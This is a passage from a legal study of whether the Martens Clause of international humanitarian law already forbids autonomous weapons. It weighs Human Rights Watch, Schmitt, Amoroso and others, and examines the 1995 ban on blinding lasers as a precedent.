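It supports the second step by arguing that existing law applies to the weapons "only in general terms". Every weapon must satisfy the rules on distinction and proportionality, but the drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have imagined a robot that decides for itself when to use force. For the third step, it relies on Shahabuddeen's textual argument that humanity and conscience must add something to custom.

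However, Human Rights Watch describes both the middle and broad readings of the clause without choosing between them. It then relies on a claim that nearly everyone could accept, that the clause "at a minimum" gives states factors to consider. This leaves the argument's conclusion unclear. On the broad reading, the first four steps would make the weapons unlawful now, but if the clause only supplies factors to consider, a government could consider them and build the weapons anyway.

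Human Rights Watch also varies the strength of the fourth step. In its summary, it says the weapons "would contravene both prongs" of the clause. In the chapter on public conscience, it begins with the milder claim that they "would raise serious concerns" under it, and ends by claiming that they contravene the dictates of public conscience. A weapon can raise serious concerns under a standard and still meet it, so the legal conclusion needs the stronger claim. Much of the evidence supports only the weaker one.

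### What the call for a treaty concedes

If the clause already prohibited autonomous weapons, a treaty would only confirm the prohibition. Human Rights Watch wants the treaty in order "to eliminate any uncertainty", which amounts to admitting that the present law is uncertain. The clause also doesn't oblige states to negotiate treaties, so the fifth step may be a good policy recommendation, but it isn't a legal duty under the clause.

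Calling for a treaty concedes little about whether the clause already forbids autonomous weapons, because states often write down rules they already accept, and a treaty can do things the clause can't. The clause protects people in armed conflict, so it bears mainly on how armies use weapons. Human Rights Watch also wants to stop governments from developing and producing autonomous weapons, since it fears that stocks would spread to forces with no regard for human life. Only a treaty could ban development and production with any precision.

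States have usually combined the clause with an explicit ban. It appears in some form in the preambles of the 1925 protocol on poison gas, the 1972 convention on biological weapons, the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, the 2008 convention on cluster munitions and the 2017 treaty on nuclear weapons, but each puts the ban itself in its articles. This suggests that governments see humanity and conscience as reasons to ban a weapon, and don't rely on the preamble to ban it.

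A more damaging admission comes in the recommendations, where Human Rights Watch asks governments to oppose the weapons publicly on the grounds set out in the clause, "in order further to develop the existing public conscience". That is a reasonable request for a campaign, but if governments still need to develop the public conscience, that conscience is a weak basis for saying that the law already forbids the weapons.

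In March 2026, the ICRC also warned that unless states set clear limits, future practice could erode existing protections, "undermining the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience" (ICRC, 2026). This could happen because customary law follows what states do and accept. If armies use autonomous weapons for years and few governments protest, lawyers will find it harder to argue that existing rules forbid them.

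### Schmitt and the cases that treaties cover

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic had already raised the clause in their 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, which said only that autonomous weapons "might contravene" it. The American law professor Michael Schmitt replied to that report in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), and his objection applies equally to the later report.

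Schmitt starts from Protocol I, which applies the clause to "cases not covered" by treaties. He sees the clause as a "failsafe mechanism" for gaps in the law and argues that few gaps remain. Treaties on incendiary weapons, mines and cluster munitions already limit what their parties may mount on an autonomous platform, the general rules on attacks govern everything else, and customary law has grown enormously since 1899. He concludes that by 2000 there was only an "exceptionally low" chance that a new weapon would comply with treaty and custom but still be unlawful under the clause.

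Schmitt's wider argument depends on the difference between an unlawful weapon and an unlawful use of a lawful one. Rifles are lawful even though a soldier can murder a civilian with one, while biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 war were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could have fired them lawfully at troops in open desert. Schmitt argues that an autonomous weapon that can't tell a soldier from a civilian would likewise be lawful against a tank formation in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes.

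The duty of precaution would then limit its use elsewhere. A commander may not choose the autonomous weapon if another available weapon would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians and without significant risk to its operator. The American government takes a similar view of existing law. In its September 2020 submission to the Group of Governmental Experts, it stated that humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems" (quoted in Shany and Shereshevsky, *Programmed to Obey*, 2025).

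Amoroso answers that Schmitt leaves the clause irrelevant, much as Russia did when it told the International Court of Justice in 1995 that the clause had become "inapplicable". The Court rejected this argument. The comparison is a little unfair, because Schmitt quotes the Court's opinion, accepts that the clause is customary law and claims only that real gaps are rare. Amoroso is more persuasive when he adds that nobody can mechanically apply principles developed for human-controlled weapons to autonomous ones.

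The dispute is about what "covered" means. Human Rights Watch treats a case as uncovered when no treaty "specifically" addresses it. Protocol I does not use that word, although the *Krupp* judges wrote that the clause applies when "specific provisions" do not cover "specific cases". Taken literally, this test is too loose, because no treaty specifically addresses helicopters, yet nobody thinks they operate in a legal gap.

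Schmitt's test, however, is too strict. The general rules apply to every weapon, so if they were enough to cover a case, no weapon could fall outside them. Article 1(2) of Protocol I would then have added nothing on new weapons from the start, because the same treaty contains the general rules. The International Court of Justice also relied on the clause when it discussed nuclear weapons, even though it held that the general rules governed them.

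A better test is whether existing rules settle the particular question in dispute. They plainly forbid using a machine to fire on a bus full of civilians, but they don't clearly settle whether a commander may let a machine choose which of several lawful targets to destroy, or which soldiers to kill, because distinction and proportionality concern who gets hurt and how badly. Schmitt could reply that states regulated attacks in great detail and never required a human to choose each target, so they left the matter to commanders. But the ICRC's commentary on Protocol I, which Human Rights Watch quotes, explains that the clause was included to keep people from assuming that whatever treaties don't prohibit is permitted. The treaties' silence therefore doesn't settle the question for either side.

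Schmitt's argument from the growth of custom is weaker than his argument from treaties. In Protocol I, the clause applies to cases not covered by the Protocol or "other international agreements", and custom is one of the things it preserves. New customary rules leave fewer questions to be settled under the clause, but they don't stop it from applying. This matters for the United States, which never joined Protocol I and is bound by many of the detailed rules on attacks only as custom.

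### How much the existing rules already forbid

Amoroso also challenges the example of the empty desert. Armies may not attack enemies who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, even where there are no civilians, and a tank crew can surrender in the desert as easily as anywhere else. Schmitt would answer that pilots already attack targets beyond visual range, where they can't see anyone surrender, and nobody calls their missiles unlawful.

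Amoroso replies that a court can punish a pilot who attacks men who have surrendered. This doesn't really answer the objection, since a pilot who could not have known about the surrender would not be guilty either. A better reply is that people have much more time to surrender unseen while a weapon searches for a day than while a missile flies for a minute.

Amoroso (2025) argues in *The Legality of Autonomous Weapons Systems Under International Humanitarian Law* that even the ordinary weapons review must go further than Schmitt allows. Reviewers have traditionally examined the weapon and left its use to commanders. The Swiss delegation in Geneva pointed out in 2016 that this division no longer works when the weapon finds and attacks a target on its own. The reviewer then has to ask whether the machine can follow the rules that normally bind human attackers. Article 36 of Protocol I requires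 states to determine whether a weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", so a reviewer could approve an autonomous weapon for use at sea and forbid it in towns.

Amoroso thinks present machines would pass part of this test. They can reliably detect a radar that is transmitting, or recognise a tank, and a South Korean sentry gun can reportedly recognise raised hands in the empty zone between the two Koreas. But present machines can't detect when a civilian has joined the fighting or a school has become a weapons store. On proportionality, software can estimate how many people an explosion would hurt, but valuing the military advantage is harder.

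Schmitt suggested that commanders could program such values in advance, for example by fixing how much civilian harm destroying a tank would justify. Amoroso objects that the value of a target changes after launch, and that the law requires the attacker to keep assessing it during the attack. That seems right, at least for a weapon that searches long enough for the battle to change.

These existing rules limit autonomous weapons considerably without the Martens Clause. That helps the people the clause is meant to protect, but it weakens the argument that the clause is what protects them. The remaining gap in the law is narrower than Human Rights Watch suggests, and consists mainly of attacks that satisfy every existing rule but in which no human chose the target.

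### What the United States and Russia have said

Even within that gap, the clause can forbid a weapon only if it sets a standard that the weapon can breach. Two of the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons addressed this question at the April 2015 CCW meeting, and Human Rights Watch quotes both in *Heed the Call*.

The United States denied that the clause is a "rule of international law" banning particular weapons, least of all weapons that did not yet exist. It added that humanity and public conscience offer "a relevant and important paradigm for discussing the moral or ethical issues" of automation in warfare. Human Rights Watch classes this position as the narrow reading. The first statement also fits the middle reading, since someone who uses the clause to interpret other rules can agree that it prohibits no weapon by itself. The second points towards the narrow reading because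 it treats humanity and conscience as matters for moral discussion and gives them no legal role.

Russia called the clause "an integral part of customary international law". This was a change from its 1995 position, but it commits Russia to very little, because a government can accept that the clause is customary law and still hold that it only preserves other customary rules.

In a 2013 note in the *Hofstra Law Review*, Tyler Evans had already explained why a government with an interest in autonomous weapons might want to make such statements. He called the clause a "tenuous but discernible threat" to these weapons. To show that a weapon violates distinction or proportionality, a lawyer has to examine how it works and what it does. But if the public conscience is a legal standard in its own right, a lawyer could condemn the weapon before anyone had built it. Evans also suggested how states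 that want such weapons might protect their interests.

Evans's adjectives for the threat, "tenuous" and "discernible", seem about right for 2013. It was tenuous because it depended on the broad reading, which most states and courts had not accepted, and discernible because no other part of the law could apply to a weapon that existed only as a plan. Amoroso pointed out in 2017 that several weapons in service already met the American definition of an autonomous weapon, and by 2026 armies were using autonomous drones in Ukraine. The clause's advantage has shrunk because lawyers can now examine how such weapons behave and can increasingly use the ordinary rules.

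### Whether the clause is too vague

Critics complain that the clause gives commanders no guidance, because telling an officer to obey the dictates of public conscience doesn't tell her whether she may launch a weapon. Paulina Rob makes a related point in Articles of War, arguing that lawyers who treat the clause as a directly applicable rule seldom state precisely what it requires.

Defenders can answer that armies already apply vague rules. Proportionality requires a commander to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, which have no common unit. The usual test is what a reasonable military commander would have done, which leaves room for honest disagreement. Amoroso cites a description of proportionality as a "secondary process of law-making", because the people who plan and carry out attacks must work out what it requires case by case.

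The comparison with proportionality is limited. Proportionality tells a commander which two things to compare, and armies have built up training, manuals and software around it. The clause gives no such guidance. But whether a kind of weapon offends humanity is a question for the officials who review it before the army buys it, rather than for a commander, and those officials have months to consider it and can take advice.

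A vague source can also yield a clear rule. "No machine may select a person as a target unless a human being has approved that target" is clearer than the proportionality rule. But two careful lawyers could derive conflicting rules from the principles of humanity, one forbidding machines to choose people as targets and the other requiring armies to use whichever weapon harms the fewest civilians.

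Staiano reports that Australia is one of the few states that expressly include the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in their weapons reviews. In 2018 Australia specified that, in these reviews, the Martens Clause only preserves customary law. It had argued in the nuclear weapons case that a weapon once compatible with public conscience might later become incompatible with it, but it evidently did not want its own reviewers to make that judgement.

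Vagueness is a more serious objection in a criminal trial, because nobody should go to prison under a rule they could not have known. Staiano gives the example of the Congolese militia commander Bosco Ntaganda, in whose case judges at the International Criminal Court invoked the clause to support their conclusion that raping members of one's own armed force can be a war crime. Staiano approves of the method in general, but notes that it may conflict with the principle of legality when judges use it to widen the definition of a crime. So even if the clause did prohibit autonomous weapons, a prosecutor might struggle to convict the first officer who used one.

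### Whether the clause bypasses consent

International law binds states largely because they have agreed to it. Since the CCW works by consensus, a government that opposes a ban on autonomous weapons can block one there. If the clause prohibited the weapons anyway, that government would be bound by a rule it had openly rejected.

Amoroso supports limits on autonomous weapons but accepts this objection. He relies on Cassese's study of the drafting history to argue that states never meant to make humanity and public conscience sources of law. In his view, even if aversion to these weapons became a true dictate of public conscience, that alone would not make them illegal.

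Human Rights Watch partly avoids the problem by counting the views of governments as evidence of public conscience. By July 2018, it reports, 26 states supported a pre-emptive ban and more than 100 had called for a legally binding instrument. In 2013, Schmitt thought states were unlikely to seriously consider a ban until the weapons' dangers and military potential were better understood. He was wrong, and the support for a ban is some evidence of real moral concern among governments.

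These numbers may even support the view that existing law does not already forbid the weapons, because a government that asks for a new treaty often believes the present law lacks the rule. Cryer distinguishes *opinio juris* from a felt need for law, and most of the hundred states seem to have expressed a need. The African Group came closer to using the clause as a standard. In April 2018 it told the CCW that letting machines choose whom to kill was "inhumane" and "against public conscience". But the group used that judgement to call for a ban, which leaves open whether its members thought the weapons were already illegal.

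Human Rights Watch also counts the many states that insist on human control, because it regards a requirement of human control as "effectively the same" as a ban on weapons without it. The two are logically equivalent, as Amoroso agrees. But Human Rights Watch admits that nobody has yet defined human control, and governments have meant very different things by autonomy. A British defence paper of 2011 reserved the word for machines "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", which no weapon could do. A government that defines autonomy this way can endorse human control without giving up any weapon it plans to buy.

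Amoroso therefore gives the clause a modest role, as support for two other arguments against the weapons. He thinks the strongest argument is that no one can be held responsible. He also thinks the argument that machines can't follow the rules is sound for present and foreseeable technology. In his view, the clause reinforces both and gives negotiators more leverage over hesitant states. *Heed the Call* claims much more for the clause, but Amoroso's view is probably the most that the evidence of consent will support.

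### Whether the weapons breach both standards

Human Rights Watch makes two different claims in the part of its case that concerns humanity. One is that machines would treat people badly because they can't feel compassion, lack the resistance to killing that most people have, and can't be programmed for every situation. They would therefore kill people whom a human soldier would have spared, and they would misjudge proportionality.

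This claim may be true, but it is largely about existing law. Schmitt pointed out in 2013 that if the weapons can't meet the legal standards, they are already unlawful as such under customary law, whatever the clause requires. If they can meet them, most of the claim fails.

Schmitt also doubts that human judgement protects people as well as his opponents suppose. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close to two American helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. Compassion does not stop people from misidentifying a target, and it does not protect someone they have mistaken for an attacker.

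The other claim is that a machine can't respect the dignity of the people it kills, however accurate it is. This claim needs the clause, since no existing rule deals with it, and opponents of the weapons disagree among themselves about it. It also doesn't support the whole of Human Rights Watch's proposed ban, which isn't limited to weapons aimed at people, because a machine that shoots at an unmanned drone kills nobody. Human Rights Watch rejects a rule confining the weapons to places with few civilians, partly because civilian property might be there and partly because enemy soldiers have dignity too.

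Shany and Shereshevsky offer a version that is easier to connect with the law. They accept, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons may become more precise than soldiers and better at following the rules. Their objection, like the argument from mercy, starts from the soldier's freedom to hold back. A machine would systematically use all the force the law allows, so it could obey every rule and still conflict with the humanitarian spirit of the rules as a whole.

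Shany and Shereshevsky write that a requirement of human control "may find some support" in the basic principles of humanitarian law, and they discuss the legal risks of relying on such principles. They find more support in human rights law. Lawyers usually hold that in battle humanitarian law prevails over human rights law because it is more specific. Shany and Shereshevsky suggest reversing this for concerns that the drafters of humanitarian law did not foresee, so that human rights law would count as the more specific law on human control.

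This idea is attractive because human rights law, unlike the Martens Clause, has a developed concept of dignity and courts that apply it. But it would have the least effect on some of the states that matter most. The United States has long denied that the main human rights treaty binds it outside its own territory, and its forces would mostly use these weapons abroad.

Polls give only limited support to the argument from public conscience, and Human Rights Watch itself says that they are not sufficient alone. Surveys show widespread unease about lethal machines without human oversight, but only a minority of people object to them on principle, however well they perform. This unease supports a demand for human control better than a finding that the clause already forbids every autonomous weapon.

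### What follows on each reading

On the narrow reading, the clause does not forbid autonomous weapons. It confirms that customary rules still apply, and no customary rule prohibits the weapons as a category. Many uses are unlawful anyway, such as sending a machine to hunt fighters in a crowded town when it can't tell them from civilians. Any further prohibition would require a treaty, or enough state practice and *opinio juris* to form a new custom. Schmitt and the American government take roughly this position.

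The middle reading requires an unclear existing rule, and Protocol I has some good candidates. Under Article 57, an attack must stop "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, but the article doesn't specify to whom this must be apparent. If it must be apparent to a person, somebody has to be able to follow the attack and call it off, whereas nobody needs to watch if a signal in the weapon's software is enough. Article 41 protects anyone who "should be recognized" as having surrendered or as too badly hurt to fight, but it doesn't specify who must recognise this.

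A court that read these rules in light of the clause would probably require a person to monitor the weapon where that is feasible. Where it isn't, the court could require the army to limit the time and area of the weapon's search so that the person who launches it can still foresee what it will attack. This would create a duty of human control, strictest for weapons aimed at people. Ship-defence guns would pass easily, but a weapon that searches a populated region for two days, out of contact with its crew, probably would not.

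This reading also holds up best against Schmitt's objection. The judges in *Kupreškić* turned to humanity and conscience when a rule was imprecise, so they did not need a case that no treaty covered. Most recent scholarship takes a similar position. Staiano uses the clause to derive general principles from existing rules, and regards this as a stopgap until states agree on a treaty. In the master's thesis *Reviving the Martens Clause* (2025), Cachide follows Cassese and likewise finds that the clause is no "standalone prohibition mechanism" but still gives lawyers a basis for limits.

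Staiano reports that Amoroso, in a 2025 article in Italian, derived a general principle from the public conscience that would support either a ban on fully autonomous weapons or a duty of human control. If that is right, he has moved some way beyond his 2017 view. Staiano says Shany and Shereshevsky reach the same conclusion from the principles of humanity, but their own wording is more guarded.

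On the broad reading of the Martens Clause, autonomous weapons could already be illegal without a treaty banning them, whatever positions the states that own them have taken in Geneva. A challenger would still have to show that treaties do not cover the case and that the weapon offends humanity or the public conscience. The clause most plausibly forbids anti-personnel autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise or recall, because the arguments from dignity, mercy and public unease all apply to them. It could not support a ban on every autonomous weapon, because too few people object to machines that shoot down missiles.

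Even the best candidate for prohibition under the clause would face a difficult precedent. In 1996, despite the General Assembly's resolutions against nuclear war, only three of the International Court of Justice's fourteen judges held that nuclear weapons are always unlawful. The record of public condemnation of autonomous weapons is not yet as strong.

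## The ban on blinding lasers as a precedent

In October 1995, nine months before the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on nuclear weapons, the parties to the CCW adopted Protocol IV, which forbids lasers designed to blind people. The ban gave opponents of these lasers much of what they wanted before any army had used the weapons widely. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the protocol to show that governments will give up a new weapon because it offends humanity and public conscience. Whether it shows this depends on why the governments agreed and on how similar the two weapons are.

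### A weapon that most governments thought was science fiction

Armies have used lasers since the 1960s to measure the distance to a target. The same kind of beam can ruin an eye because the lens focuses it onto a tiny spot on the retina, concentrating it about 100,000 times. By the mid-1970s American companies were developing weapons that exploited this. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, cites estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on such lasers by 1995 without putting any system fully into service. Human Rights Watch reported that two of them, Stingray and Dazer, went to the 1991 Gulf War but that nobody used them there.

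In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was already illegal. Louise Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states with an interest in laser weapons objected, and most of the others thought they were science fiction.

Articles in military journals suggested otherwise, so the ICRC held four meetings of experts. In June 1989 laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers discussed whether anyone was likely to make the weapons and what effects the weapons would have. A technical group studied the effects on the eye in 1990. Later that year doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban repeatedly argued that blinding a soldier is better than killing him. The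 last meeting, in April 1991, brought together 37 government officials from 22 countries, who discussed the law in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether blinding people with lasers was already illegal, but the great majority wanted a specific rule and suggested adding a protocol to the CCW.

Doswald-Beck recalls that many officials readily accepted limits that protect civilians, but had trouble with the idea that the law also limits what an army may do to enemy soldiers during the fighting. Opponents of anti-personnel autonomous weapons face the same difficulty when they argue that a soldier who is a lawful target can still be wronged by how he is killed.

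### Whether blinding was already unlawful

The US Army's lawyers had already reached a conclusion. In the *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), which the ICRC reprints in its casebook, they found that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful. They gave four main reasons:

- Every effective weapon causes suffering, and the rule forbids only unnecessary suffering. Lawyers must therefore compare a laser with the other weapons that soldiers face.
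- Bombs, mines and grenades also blind soldiers, and often kill them as well, so a laser is more humane.
- A rangefinder aimed at a tank may lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it. It would be contradictory to forbid aiming a laser at a soldier walking ten metres away.
- Governments had repeatedly failed to support proposals for a ban, and nobody would need a new rule if the weapons were already illegal.

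Experts at the meetings answered the comparison with other weapons. According to Peters, conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of the soldiers they hit, and roughly half of all wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. Soldiers blinded by a laser never return to duty. An army could also blind soldiers first and then shoot them, so lasers would not necessarily replace deadlier weapons.

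The tank example is weaker than it looks because the law often distinguishes harm that an attacker intends from harm that accompanies a lawful attack. Doswald-Beck compares this distinction to the rule on civilians, whom an army may not target although it may harm some of them while attacking something else.

The argument that failed proposals to ban a weapon are evidence of its legality is harder to dismiss. Sweden answered in a 1994 working paper that a general principle is not enough when governments need a definite conclusion about a particular weapon. India supported a protocol because it believed that intentional blinding already violated the law. So a government that asks for a treaty doesn't necessarily concede that the weapon is lawful. But a military lawyer can still use failed proposals as evidence of legality, as in the memorandum, and could do the same with years of failed attempts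 to ban autonomous weapons.

In May 1995 the ICRC went further than its own experts and called blinding as a method of warfare illegal under existing law. Carnahan (1996), in *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, writes that the ICRC had never before publicly denounced a specific method of warfare as a violation of international law. Carnahan, a former US Air Force lawyer, thinks the ICRC was wrong, because the rule against unnecessary suffering weighs the suffering against the military advantage and does not prohibit an injury merely because it is severe. He also feared that the ICRC, which often monitors trials of prisoners of war, might now accept a charge of blinding against a soldier whose own government considered the act lawful.

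Carnahan states the usual test correctly, but it requires a military advantage to weigh against the harm. It became clearer a few months later whether blinding lasers offered one.

### Why the United States changed its position

The CCW's review conference was supposed to be about landmines. Sweden pressed hard to leave room for a new protocol, and by January 1995 twenty-five countries had spoken in favour of one on lasers. Only the United States opposed any such protocol. In February President Bill Clinton told members of Congress that negotiating about lasers might distract from the more urgent problem of mines. Since the conference would probably decide by consensus, a firm American refusal could have blocked the protocol.

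That spring Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, advertised a portable laser at an arms fair in South-East Asia, with a leaflet saying it could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes in May, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the Defense Secretary, William Perry, in favour of a ban. The Pentagon reviewed its policy.

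On 1 September Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and supported negotiations against them. The day before, according to Peters, the army had signed a $16.8 million contract for the rifle-mounted system. The Pentagon cancelled the programme on 5 October, while the delegates in Vienna were completing the protocol.

Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, gave the fullest explanation that Peters records for the change. "Whether legal or not", he said, blinding seemed to be something "that many people were uncomfortable with", and there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The discomfort looks like conscience, but the lack of military requirements suggests that the Pentagon gave up very little by following it. That lack also weakens the legal case for the weapon, because suffering that serves no military requirement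 is unnecessary on Carnahan's own test.

Self-interest also favored a ban. The US Marine Corps had warned that an enemy with lasers could blind marines looking through binoculars, rangefinders and target designators. An army that relied heavily on optical equipment would be especially vulnerable if blinding lasers became common, and the ICRC's experts had predicted in 1991 that rich countries would keep their monopoly on these weapons for 20 or 30 years at most.

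### What the protocol forbids and what it allows

The German chairman set aside four half-day sessions in Vienna for blinding lasers, and a small group of states agreed on the most difficult wording in private. The resulting protocol has four short articles.

Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is their only purpose in combat or one of several. It protects the naked eye and eyes with glasses or contact lenses. The American delegates said that "specifically" covered weapons with blinding as one of several purposes, but the French understood it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded the delegates to spell out the American meaning in the text.

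Parties also may not transfer the weapons to anyone. Austria had argued that a party could otherwise sell them to a state outside the protocol. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require inspections, and the conference dropped the idea.

Article 2 deals with ordinary military lasers. An earlier draft would have forbidden soldiers to use any laser beam to blind people. Britain and the United States worried that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. The German delegation replied that the potential victims mattered more than the potential defendants. The final article instead requires governments to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanent blindness, including by training their troops. Article 3 confirms that the protocol doesn't cover blinding as a side effect of the legitimate use of lasers.

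Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an incurable and seriously disabling loss of sight. A person counts as seriously disabled if they see less well at 20 feet than a normally sighted person sees at 200, as measured on the standard eye chart. An eye specialist told the delegates that this test measures blurred vision, as with cataracts, and is poorly suited to retinal burns. The delegates kept it because no other internationally recognised measure existed.

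The protocol therefore allows armies to use rangefinders, target designators and lasers that burn or kill. It also allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, although Doswald-Beck notes that any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. The largest gap concerns people looking through binoculars, since Article 1 protects only unenhanced vision and Article 3 mentions lasers used against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding such a person is still deliberate, because the beam passes through the binoculars without damaging them.

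Some military lawyers read the text more loosely. Peters describes a US Army memorandum of November 1995 claiming that the protocol banned only mass blinding and allowed blinding individual soldiers. Perry rejected this interpretation in May 1996.

### Who invoked public conscience

The protocol's text mentions neither humanity nor conscience, though it belongs to a convention with the Martens Clause in its preamble. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, makes the case for the parallel with autonomous weapons, but none of the government statements it quotes mentions the clause or public conscience. Governments spoke of inhumane weapons, suffering, the danger to civilians and the need for clear law. The record doesn't support the claim, made in a memorandum on the website of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, that the parties recognised blinding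 lasers as contrary to the public conscience.

The ICRC appealed to the conscience of humanity in a September 1994 brochure, which had blinded soldiers of the First World War on its cover. A representative of the United Nations Development Programme told the conference that blinding lasers were "abhorrent to the conscience of humanity". The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and veterans' organisations joined the call for a ban.

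The European Parliament used the words of the Martens Clause when it declared that blinding as a method of warfare violated established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. Human Rights Watch dates this declaration to June 1995 and presents it as part of the pressure that led to the protocol. The Parliament did call for a ban that June, but according to Doswald-Beck the resolution with the Martens wording dates from 16 November, a month after the conference had adopted the protocol. That resolution therefore can't have contributed to the protocol's adoption.

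Doswald-Beck made the most careful use of the clause at the 1991 expert meeting. She argued that governments could restrict a weapon for policy reasons, and that in doing so they should take particular account of the clause's criteria. Christopher Greenwood, who defends the narrow reading, had made a compatible point in 1989. He thought that the burden of blinded veterans on society fell outside the legal concept of injury, but that states could properly consider it when deciding whether to make new law. So even people who denied that the clause prohibited anything could consider it relevant to the protocol.

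The 1995 ban on blinding lasers reflected the conscience of a fairly small group of informed people. Most governments knew little about the weapon at first, and the press and politicians paid far more attention to landmines. The ban did not need a poll or mass movement, because doctors and blinded veterans could explain the harm to officials in terms that were hard to dispute. This fits the view of public conscience as considered judgement better than the view of it as majority opinion.

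### Does the analogy hold?

Human Rights Watch finds five parallels between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. Both raise concerns under the Martens Clause, threaten civilians, would spread to armed groups and repressive governments, leave doubts about existing law, and use technology with legitimate purposes that a ban could leave alone. It acknowledges that the legal problems differ and that autonomous weapons are a much broader class with the potential to revolutionise war, but concludes that these differences make a ban more urgent.

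Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, replied within weeks in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She combined her own study of weapons bans with a similar one by Sean Watts and listed twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. For example, a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective or has substitutes, the ban's scope is clear and narrow, and others can identify violations. Most of the conditions fitted blinding lasers, but she found only one, civil society engagement, that favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof points out that a weapon's great danger may be a good reason to want a ban, but it doesn't make the states that want the weapon more willing to give it up.

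Her list has exceptions. Armies had long relied on anti-personnel mines, which by her list counts against a ban, yet most states gave them up. But she does identify how blinding lasers differ from autonomous weapons.

Blinding lasers were easier to give up than autonomous weapons would be. The Pentagon could find no requirement for blinding lasers, and it cancelled its rifle-mounted laser five weeks after ordering it, before any soldier depended on it. An autonomous weapon can attack when the enemy jams the radio link to its operator, and it can react faster than any person. Armies already use autonomous drones in Ukraine, so a government that accepted a ban on autonomous weapons would have to give up something its soldiers value.

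Blinding lasers cause a specific injury that people can imagine and fear, while autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury. Human Rights Watch argues that both raise concerns about the effects on victims. But the objection to autonomous weapons is mostly about how the decision is made. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer observe that campaigners have relied on the argument that worked against mines and cluster munitions, that the weapon can't distinguish civilians from combatants. Better sensors could weaken that argument, but technical improvements could not answer the objection to blinding lasers, which are designed to blind.

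An essay on the legal site Just Security argues that advances in treating blindness are undermining the ICRC's claim that victims of blinding lasers could never recover. It also argues that the law should rely on principles instead of denouncing particular technologies.

**Ease of definition.** The negotiators could define the laser by what its makers designed it to do. Autonomy is a function that many kinds of weapon can have, and that an operator may be able to switch on or off. In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), Crootof complained that nobody had yet given a coherent definition of it for the law of armed conflict. Governments could partly solve this by following the drafting of Protocol IV and forbidding weapons designed, as one of their combat functions, to select and strike people without human intervention. Such a ban would not cover ship-defence guns, but it would be much harder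 to enforce than the laser ban. Anyone could read about blinding in Norinco's leaflet, but an inspector who examines a captured drone may not be able to tell whether a person approved its last target.

Crootof notes that American forces in Iraq used dazzlers, lasers that blind people only temporarily and can often replace blinding lasers. There are doubts about whether dazzlers are harmless, so the better substitute is probably an ordinary rifle, which every army already had. A remotely piloted drone can replace an autonomous one in many attacks, but not when the enemy cuts the connection or a person would react too slowly.

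The analogy is strongest on dual use. Armies needed lasers for measuring and aiming, and Peters points out that someone could turn almost any of these into a weapon against eyes. So states banned a purpose rather than the technology. A ban on autonomous weapons could likewise allow self-driving vehicles and piloted drones. The difference is that making a piloted drone autonomous may take only new software, so a government could keep the prohibited capability in reserve without anyone noticing.

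Protocol IV supports a narrower conclusion than the one Human Rights Watch draws. It shows that states can ban a weapon before it spreads, even when lawyers disagree about whether it is already unlawful, but it is weak evidence about weapons that major armies want. A ban confined to anti-personnel autonomous weapons would be the closest match, since it would resemble the laser protocol in scope and in protecting soldiers as well as civilians. Even that ban would require governments to give up more than they did in 1995.

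Crootof herself favors regulation and has proposed a framework convention on autonomous weapons, with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, also argues for regulation, using as a model the CCW's 1996 protocol on landmines, which restricted mines without banning them outright.

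### Conscience in the preambles of other treaties

Four other treaties appeal to conscience more openly than Protocol IV does, each in its preamble.

| Treaty | Appeal to conscience | Major powers outside it | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Their use would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind" | None | The Soviet Union joined and secretly ran a large weapons programme |
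| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | "the role of public conscience in furthering the principles of humanity" | United States, Russia, China, India | Russia laid mines across Ukraine; the United States agreed in 2024 to send mines to Ukraine |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | The same phrase, and the Martens Clause itself | United States, Russia, China, India | Russia and Ukraine used them; the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023 |
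| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Any use would be "abhorrent to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience" | All nine nuclear-armed states | All nine kept their arsenals |

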